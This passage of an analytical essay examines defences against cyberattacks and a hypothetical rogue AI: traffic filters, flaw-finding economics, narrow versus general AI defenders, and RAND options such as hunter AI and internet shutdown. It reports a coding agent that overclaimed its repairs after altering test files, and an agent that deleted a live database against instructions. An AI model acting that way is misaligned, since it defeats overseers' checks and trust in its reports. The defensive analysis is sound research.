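The closest working equivalent of Phalanx on a computer network is a filter against denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker sends a website so much traffic that real visitors can't reach it. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for roughly a fifth of websites, described an attack late in 2025 that peaked at 31.4 terabits per second and lasted 35 seconds. Nobody could have read an alert and approved a response in that time. Cloudflare says its automatic systems respond to attacks of this type in about three seconds on average.

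The filter follows a fixed sequence:

1. It samples the packets, the small units into which networks divide data, as they arrive.
2. It looks for features that many of them share, such as the same length, port number and settings.
3. If the number with one set of features passes a threshold, it writes a rule that drops packets matching them.
4. It removes the rule once the flood stops.

The filter has all four limits of a bounded defence. It acts only on matching packets, only on the provider's own network and only while the flood lasts, and it can only drop or slow traffic. It writes its own rules, so it can keep up with an attacker who changes the packets, but the form of those rules is fixed.

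The attack also has most of the properties that make a missile easier to defend against. It is short, it has to come to its target, and its size makes it easy to detect. Suppose a site normally receives 10 gigabits per second. During a flood of 31.4 terabits per second, more than 99.9% of arriving traffic is hostile. Most network detectors struggle because hostile traffic is rare, but here it is so common that the base rate helps the detector. Mistakes also do little harm, since a visitor whose packets the filter drops can usually reload the page. And Cloudflare spreads incoming traffic over hundreds of locations, so an attacker would need to exceed the capacity of its whole network, upwards of 400 terabits per second, to saturate it.

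Attackers can do better with fewer, more carefully made requests. If a million hijacked devices each load a shop's search page once a minute, their traffic looks like that of ordinary customers, and filtering it requires judging intent. A sudden crowd of real customers can look like an attack for the same reason. Such filters protect only the websites that use them.

Concentrating the defence in a few companies also creates a common point of failure. On 18 November 2025 a file that Cloudflare's software used to detect automated visitors grew past its expected size, and the software crashed across the network. Many websites were cut off for about three hours. Staff at first suspected a huge denial-of-service attack.

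This success supports only a limited conclusion, mainly because a flood of traffic blocks access without copying files or taking over machines. A rogue AI that wanted to stay hidden would avoid it. Traffic filters show that a fast, bounded, automatic defence can work on a computer network against an attack that resembles a missile.

### Whether defenders gain as both sides invest

For attacks that bandwidth caps and traffic filters do not stop, much depends on how many software flaws remain for an attacker to use. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) summarises the result as follows: extra investment tends to help the attacker when both sides invest little, and the defender when both invest a lot. This is because any fixed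 system has a finite number of flaws.

A simplified version makes this easy to see. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds each flaw with the same probability p. The defender repairs everything it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if it has found it and the defender has not, so the expected number of usable flaws is

100 × p × (1 − p)

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average | Chance that it has at least one |
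|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | Over 99% |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

More searching on both sides makes the defender worse off until each side finds half the flaws, and better off after that. But the defender has to find far more than half of them before the attacker is likely to have none left to exploit.

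AI searchers have clearly moved software along this table in 2026, though it is hard to say how far. Willison (2026) quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains parts of the Linux kernel, as saying that AI-generated security reports to open-source projects were mostly wrong until about March, when good ones suddenly began to arrive. The 432 Linux flaws under discussion in July are consistent with this, but the kernel's maintainers assign an official number to almost any fix that might affect security, so the count is a poor measure of how serious the flaws were.

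Firefox is a better test, because successive models searched the same browser. Early in 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws there in two weeks. In April Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had found 271 more, all of which Mozilla fixed in one release. If those were all the flaws that remained, the earlier model had found less than 8% of the total. Mozilla's staff concluded, as Garfinkel and Dafoe had, that the defects are finite and defenders can eventually find them all. However, the two searches may have differed in effort and in what they counted, and Mozilla had access to the stronger model before the public did.

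Defenders could estimate how many flaws they have yet to find by comparing independent searches. If one search finds 40 flaws, another finds 50, and 20 are the same, the total is probably about 40 × 50 / 20, or 100. Together the searches have found 70, so about 30 remain. The estimate is too low if both searchers tend to notice the same things, which is likely for two AI models with similar training.

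Repairing software flaws seems to lag behind finding them, but less than it used to. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the U.S. defence research agency DARPA, automatic systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and correctly repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

A repair helps only once people install it. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Let q be the share of repairs that an organisation installs in time. The number of usable flaws becomes 100 × p × (1 − q × p). If each side finds 99.9% of the flaws, about one is usable when q is 99%, and about 50 are when q is 50%. In this model, if an organisation installs half the repairs or fewer, it never benefits when both sides search better, because the attacker's improvement outweighs its own.

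Assuming a finite number of flaws is also an idealisation. Murphy and Stone point out that companies keep adding features, suppliers change their code, and repairs sometimes introduce new flaws. If a program gains ten flaws a month, the defender has to search each new version thoroughly before releasing it. Well-funded companies can do that, but Murphy and Stone expect many others to fall further behind, partly because AI makes it worthwhile to attack targets that were previously too small.

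### People, time and coverage

One critic of RAND replies that several of the safeguards RAND relies on have already failed against human attackers. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, crossed the air gap around Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, probably on USB sticks that people carried in. A Faraday cage doesn't help if somebody opens the door, and an attacker can get past encryption by deceiving whoever holds the key. A superintelligent attacker would presumably be better at getting past all of these safeguards.

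The examples are fair, but each depends on a person, and none shows an attacker breaking a mathematical or physical limit. They do little to undermine RAND's claim about limits, but they weaken the claim that systems built on those limits will be reliable. The critic accepts that chains of several people are one of the stronger parts of the proposal but doubts that AIvan's chance of success becomes vanishingly small.

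Defenders may be able to make security depend on fewer people. *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* suggests having an AI review every sensitive command, block the very suspicious ones and alert another employee. The AI could also carry out risky tasks itself, so that staff no longer need the permissions an attacker would try to obtain through them. This closes one route around the defences but puts more trust in the AI reviewer, which an attacker may also be able to deceive.

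Lack of time is a harder problem to solve through engineering. RAND proposes that people evaluate safeguards repeatedly as threats change, but the critic argues that this could take years, which is too long if AI capabilities rise quickly. RAND's own *Planning and Preparedness* says that people must develop the tools for a crisis long before it arrives. Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), warns that ordinary cybersecurity safeguards may be insufficient in a loss of control incident. But companies and governments would have to pay for most of the work before they had seen the attack it was meant to stop, and many of them doubt that such an attack will ever come.

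The work must also cover nearly everything an attacker could use, including weapons, power stations, water supplies, food production and self-driving cars, many of which are connected to the internet. If 10,000 such systems each have a 99.9% chance of withstanding attack, and their failures are independent, about ten will fail. That is tolerable if an attacker needs a thousand of them, but disastrous if one is enough. If they all run the same software, a single flaw could compromise most of them at once, and the 99.9% figure would be a poor guide to how many fail.

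The four chokepoints also do not cover attacks that nobody has imagined, because a defender cannot know beforehand which step a new kind of weapon must pass through. Drexler's proposal to limit any actor's physical capabilities addresses this better than encryption does, since even an unfamiliar weapon requires materials and energy. However, it needs much wider surveillance than a bandwidth cap or a traffic filter.

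If the hardening did work, it would protect against not only rogue AI but also criminals, hostile governments and companies trying to seize power, including those using freely downloadable models with every safeguard removed. An AI developer can do little to stop people from using a model this way once it is public.

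## Whether many narrow defenders can replace one general defender

A traffic filter or a cap on outgoing data works even if nobody understands the attack. But finding an intruder that no alarm has caught, connecting clues from different machines, and choosing a response all depend on understanding it. Human security teams do this work now, acting as general agents. Drexler hopes that a collection of AI services could do it instead, with each service confined to its own task.

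### One intrusion, six services

Suppose a water company's logs show an engineer's account logging in at two in the morning from an unfamiliar computer and copying the settings of forty pumps. The company could divide its response among six services:

| Service | What it produces | Limits that engineers can fix beforehand | Where open-ended judgement returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | A ranked list of alerts | It can only read logs | What counts as unusual |
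| Investigate | An account of what happened | Read-only access and a time limit | Which clue to follow, and when to stop |
| Propose | A recommended response | A list of permitted actions | How to weigh one response against another |
| Approve | Yes or no | A written rule | Cases that the rule does not cover |
| Isolate | One machine disconnected for an hour | One action, which expires | Almost nowhere |
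| Repair | A corrected program | Tests that the new version must pass | What the program ought to do |

Isolation, the one-hour disconnection described earlier, is the easiest to bound. Repair is nearly as easy to bound if engineers know the flaw and have good tests.

Investigation is much harder. If each answer raises three new questions, four rounds of enquiry produce 120 questions, and nobody can list them in advance because the later ones depend on the earlier answers. The company can stop the investigator after an hour, but the investigator will then fail to finish following an intruder's trail if it is long enough. The investigator also has to read almost everything, including email, payments and door records, so engineers can limit its actions much more tightly than its access to information.

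Proposing a response is also difficult, because there are many options and they carry risks. Even if the defender can only disconnect machines, forty machines give it about a trillion combinations to choose from. Disconnecting the engineer's computer alerts the intruder, but leaving it connected gives the intruder more time. Disconnecting the pumps could cut off the water.

A collection of narrow services also needs a way to decide when a case should go back a step, for instance because the proposed response needs more evidence. A fixed script could do that, but only for the sequences its programmers foresaw. If a language model picks the next service, the collection as a whole pursues a goal over time and chooses its own steps, which makes it an agent even though no single service is one.

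Drexler argues that a system of competing services need not behave like one agent with one goal. A commenter on his 2023 review objected that this is true of some collections of services, but that he had not shown it for the kind he proposes. The objection seems fair in this case, since the water company would build all six services to serve one purpose. Dividing the work still helps, because each hand-off leaves a record that people can read. It also limits the coordinator to what the services can do, so if none of them can send an email or log in to an outside computer, the coordinator can't either.

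### Speed and coherence

As an alternative to a single powerful agent, Drexler proposes that people ask several AI systems for plans, have others criticise the plans, and then choose. He wrote in 2023 that he knew of no persuasive argument that a single agent would be more valuable or safer, and that building one seemed riskier and harder.

The same commenter replied that people will build such agents anyway, because they are economically and militarily attractive, and that stopping a rogue one may require an aligned "guardian" agent that can act as quickly. His argument relies on the OODA loop, the fighter pilot John Boyd's name for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A side that completes the cycle faster leaves its opponent responding to a situation that has already changed. The commenter expects a group of services to complete each cycle more slowly than one agent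 would.

For a rough calculation, suppose each of the six services needs 20 seconds of work and 5 seconds to receive the case, while a single agent does the same work with no hand-offs. Suppose also that the attacker moves to a new machine every 51 seconds, the fastest breakout time CrowdStrike recorded in 2024.

| | Time per cycle | Attacker's moves in that time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no human approval | 120 seconds | About 2 |
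| Six services, no human approval | 150 seconds | About 3 |
| One agent, ten-minute approval | 720 seconds | About 14 |
| Six services, ten-minute approval | 750 seconds | About 15 |

Hand-offs between narrow defenders delay the response by one move, and human approval delays it by twelve. Much of the speed that people credit to a unified agent therefore comes from letting it act without asking. A company can authorise the isolating service in advance to do the same, and keep the other work divided among narrow defenders.

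The gap could be wider in practice, because a single agent with the whole case in memory would not have to reread it at each step. But in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, detection alone took between two and five days, so a few seconds per hand-off hardly matter by comparison.

A better argument for a single agent is that narrow services can interfere with each other. One service might lock a stolen account that another is watching to learn where the intruder goes. A repair service might restore a server from a backup that an investigating service is about to find infected. The usual remedy is a shared record that every service reads before acting. That works if the services keep it up to date, but it also gives an attacker one place to plant false information that would mislead them all.

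Another commenter argued that nobody can be sure a system that modifies itself is still the one that passed its acceptance tests, so a military would turn to it only if it were already losing. The first commenter answered that the guardian would not need to modify itself, but would need to see the whole situation at once and decide from there. He also thought that intelligence far above human level might add little in such a conflict, because there would be limited data to learn from. He thought persuasion might be an exception, but expected it to work slowly enough for a group of services to keep up.

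Separating advice from the power to act narrows the disagreement considerably. A single model could read everything and only give advice, while separate services held the power to act. The water company would then get most of the coherence of a general defender without creating an agent that can do whatever it decides. It would still respond more slowly when a person had to judge the advice.

Gwern makes the economic version of the critics' argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, where a "tool" is a system that only supplies information or advice. He argues that an AI that acts on its own is worth more than one that waits for a person to carry out its advice, so organisations that use agents will outcompete those that don't. He adds that a system learns better if it can choose its own actions, such as which data to examine or which calculation to run.

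If Gwern is right, the water company might start with six services and a human approver, then drop the approver after the first busy month. This is a prediction about what people will do under competition. It suggests that the division could be hard to maintain, but it does not show that a defence made of services would fail.

### A repair contest without people

The AI Cyber Challenge provides the best evidence that machines can do part of this work unaided. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now puts the number of planted flaws in the 2025 final at 63 instead of 70. By that count, the seven finalists' systems together found 86% of the flaws and repaired 68%. Teams had found 37% in the semifinal a year earlier.

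The systems also supplied patches for 11 of the 18 unplanted flaws they found. They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest that draws on all seven teams' code, describes how it worked. The systems ran for about 143 hours with no human help, and each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. To prove a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave. A repair had to remove the flaw and leave the program working. The scoring penalised teams that submitted many wrong answers. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on the winning system, reports that the systems had no internet access apart from approved language models and the resources they needed for building.

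The organisers imposed all four limits of a bounded defence. They chose the software, kept the systems inside the contest, set the hours and defined what a system could submit.

The weak points were mostly in the engineering that connected each system's parts. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points against 219.4 for the runner-up. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to how reliably their systems ran. The second- and third-placed systems did well early and then nearly stopped scoring, probably after one large program filled their disks. Another team's system stopped working when its central scheduler ran out of memory. A fourth team lost most of its repair points because of a fault in the code that submitted its repairs.

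The flaws were often not very hard to find. Fuzzing, a standard technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs, found about half of them when the researchers ran it under good conditions. They conclude that a system that reliably applied standard techniques could have finished in the top three.

A defence made of many narrow parts can be unreliable. One finalist's system had 53 components, and reliability problems prevented much of its work from scoring. No attacker caused those failures, but a real attacker would look for such weak points between components. The winner also combined many parts, including several independent flaw-finders and eight repair agents with different strategies, so the approach can work if the parts run dependably.

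The contest tested only the repair service and the detection of flaws, not intruders. No system had to work out what an intruder wanted or decide whether to shut something down, and nobody changed the planted flaws in response to what the systems did.

### General models in narrow jobs

*A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) used the contest's data to compare specialised and general designs directly, on 19 of the flaws, all in Java programs. Three of the four designs were built for repairing flaws: a fixed sequence of steps, a single agent with repair tools, and a team of specialised agents. The fourth was Claude Code, a general programming agent from Anthropic. The table shows how many of the 19 flaws each design repaired with each underlying model.

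| Design | With GPT-5 | With Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence of steps | 12 | 10 |
| One specialised agent | 12 | 13 |
| Team of specialised agents | 13 | 8 |
| General programming agent | Not tested | 16 |

The team divided its work much as the water company would, with separate agents to fetch relevant code, look for the cause, plan the repair, write it, test it and review failures. With GPT-5, easy flaws took five calls to these agents, and the hardest one the team repaired took 60. On two flaws it could not repair, the team mostly kept fetching code and never settled on where the fault was. Open-ended search caused the trouble here too, even though the task was only to repair a known flaw.

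Xu and colleagues attribute the general agent's lead partly to its ability to write its own search scripts, while the specialised systems had a fixed set of tools. It also used the most tokens. A sample of nineteen flaws is too small to conclude much from the difference between 16 and 13, but the gap between 16 and 8 for the same underlying model is harder to attribute to chance.

The general agent also claimed to have repaired all 19. When the researchers ran the full tests, three repairs did not count, because either the program failed its tests or the agent had altered the test files. An agent that alters its own tests is acting outside its task, so the company would have to keep the tests where the agent cannot change them.

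The result weakens the case for specialised workers more than the case for bounded defence, because the general agent was doing a narrow job on a contained copy of a program, and outside tests checked its work. This fits Drexler's 2023 view that general ability makes a system easier to specialise. On this view, people have to limit the authority they give the system and enforce those limits from outside.

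### How much freedom each job needs

Defenders currently seem to give their systems less freedom than attackers do. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) reviewed 274 papers and sorted systems by how much authority their designers gave them. Level 0 systems only recommend, level 1 systems assist a human operator, level 2 systems carry out parts of a job but need approval for critical decisions, and level 3 systems work from start to finish with little or no human involvement. The survey found that attacking systems were more autonomous, and that defensive ones often had to wait for human approval.

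The levels measure permission, not skill, since the same model could run at level 1 in one product and level 3 in another. The survey covers published research systems, which may differ from those that companies and criminals use. But the difference between attacking and defensive systems makes sense, because an attacking system that makes a mistake in a test network loses an attempt, while a defensive system that makes one may interrupt its owner's business.

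Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to decide when a defender may act alone. He asks how much harm a wrong action would do, how quickly people could undo it, whether there is time for a person to review it, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could manipulate the information behind it. He considers reversibility the most important. An accountable person then sets an "action envelope", which is a class of reversible actions that a machine may take at full speed while people watch and can stop it. His recommendations include the following:

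| Action | Greatest freedom allowed | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Rank alerts | The machine works alone | Ranking changes nothing on the network |
| Block a suspicious source | The machine acts within its envelope | The block expires automatically |
| Isolate a working machine | The machine acts within its envelope | The company has tested automatic restoration; if not, a person approves |
| Install a machine-written repair | The machine acts within its envelope | Tests pass, and the company can undo the change automatically |
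| Interpret odd behaviour in a control system | The machine only advises | An attacker may have shaped what looks normal |
| Change the envelope or disable a protection | A person decides | Always |

At the water company, detection, isolation and repair could be largely automated. If the odd behaviour appeared in the pumps' control system, automated investigation would only advise a person. Ghanem's rules therefore leave people in charge of roughly the steps that still need open-ended judgement, but do not make those steps faster.

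The company might try to save time by having a second AI model approve what the first proposes. This works less well than it seems if both models find the same cases difficult. Suppose one case in ten is hard. On hard cases the proposer chooses a wrong response half the time and the approver misses half of its mistakes. On easy cases both figures are 5%. Averaged over all cases, each model fails 9.5% of the time. If the failures were independent, a wrong response would get past both in about 0.9% of cases. The true figure is

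0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 2.7%

Ghanem expects models to fail together more often if they share training data or descend from the same earlier model, even if different companies sell them. He wants organisations to measure how often two systems fail together instead of assuming that systems from different vendors fail independently. Checks that do not rely on learning, such as automatic tests and proof checkers, complement a model better because they fail for other reasons, although each covers only what people specified for it.

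He cites two 2026 preprints on AI-written programs. In one, letting three versions of a program vote cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In the other, a vote among five gave less than half the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. Mixing models therefore helps, but much less than you would estimate by multiplying their error rates.

Ghanem's central claim is that models which build, defend and test software will fail together. He labels this a hypothesis, and his article contains no experiment of its own. He also warns against asking a person to approve every action, because people who have to approve a long stream of mostly correct actions soon stop checking them. He expects that reviewing a sample of a bounded system's actions would catch more errors, though nobody has tested this.

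One case he describes shows why he trusts reversibility more than instructions. In 2025 a programming agent deleted a company's live database despite an instruction to freeze changes, but the company recovered the data from a backup.

### Sending AI after a rogue AI

All of these defenders stay on their owner's machines, but a rogue AI that had spread around the world would be running mostly on other people's. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice if such an AI posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. One option is to send out "tool AI" (narrow systems with little or no agency) in one of two forms.

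The first is "digital vermin", programs that copy themselves onto any computer they can enter and use up its processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. They would need to be good at breaking into systems and able to rewrite themselves to survive in new surroundings. They could succeed only if the rogue AI had not already closed the security holes they needed to get in. Vermeer would ideally include a kill switch, but he treats it as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find and use it.

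The second is "hunter/killer AI", which would track the rogue AI from machine to machine and remove it. It would have to be capable enough to beat an adaptable opponent while staying under human control. Vermeer thinks these requirements may be incompatible, since a defender without the rogue AI's independence might lose to it. The hunter's one clear advantage is computing power. It could have whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal whatever it used, and that might make up for the restrictions on the hunter.

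Vermeer calls both ideas speculative and warns that people could lose control of the tools themselves. He concludes that existing technical measures are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has already spread, so preventing that situation matters most.

The vermin also show that a defence can have a narrow goal without being bounded. Their goal of using up processing power is very simple, but they could enter any computer, anywhere, including a hospital's, and without a working kill switch nobody could say when they would stop. Their methods would also change as they spread, so none of the four limits would hold. Vermeer's category of tool AI is supposed to have had its agency removed or restricted, and a program that rewrites itself in order to survive fits that description badly.

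### A wrong shot and a wrong shutdown

Another of Vermeer's options is to shut down the internet. In theory, a fixed list of what to switch off and for how long would bound the task well. One way to shut it down is to disable the root servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine of them headquartered in the United States. Most lookups of website names would probably fail after about a day. People would then struggle to reach websites, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

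Physically disconnecting the main exchange points and undersea cables would be harder to get around. But there are more than a thousand exchange points and many private links, and Vermeer expects that traffic would slow rather than stop. Either kind of shutdown would also interrupt essential services, even if the alarm were false, and hamper the people trying to remove the AI.

A mistaken interception usually does permanent but confined harm. The Patriot crews who fired at friendly aircraft in 2003 killed three people, but nobody outside the two aircraft was harmed. Mistakenly disconnecting one laptop for an hour is a much smaller error. But mistakenly shutting down a whole network can harm distant people who don't know they depend on it, and some of that harm, such as the effects of a missed surgery, will outlast the shutdown.

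These costs determine how sure a defender has to be before it acts. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, C the cost of acting wrongly and L the loss if the threat is real and nobody acts. If the response always works, acting is better on average when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when

p > C / (C + L)

The table uses invented sums of money for the network cases. For the ship, L is the 37 sailors who died on USS Stark.

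| Response | Cost if wrong (C) | Loss if nobody acts (L) | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire at what might be a two-seat jet | 2 lives | 37 lives | 5% |
| Fire at what might be an airliner with 290 people aboard | 290 lives | 37 lives | 89% |
| Disconnect one laptop for an hour | $100 | $100,000 | 0.1% |
| Shut down a company's network for a day | $10 million | $50 million | 17% |

If the shutdown would stop only one attack in five, its expected benefit falls to $10 million and the threshold for ordering it rises from 17% to 50%. Vermeer's doubts about whether an internet shutdown would work are therefore another reason, besides the harm it would do, not to order one on uncertain evidence.

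The low threshold for the laptop also makes sense only if mistakes happen one at a time. If thousands of companies install the same isolating program and it wrongly reacts to the same harmless update, many small disconnections add up to a shutdown, much as happened with CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024. Engineers could limit the program to disconnecting, say, 20 machines at once. But an intruder who knew the limit could use it up first by setting off 20 false alarms, the way a salvo empties a gun's magazine.

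On the network described earlier, only about one in a thousand of a good detector's alarms was real. An alarm there barely justifies disconnecting a laptop and falls far short of justifying a shutdown. Raising the probability that an alarm is real from 0.1% to the 17% needed for a shutdown takes further evidence, such as where else the account has been used and whether its owner was asleep. The investigating service collects this evidence, and nobody can list its steps in advance.
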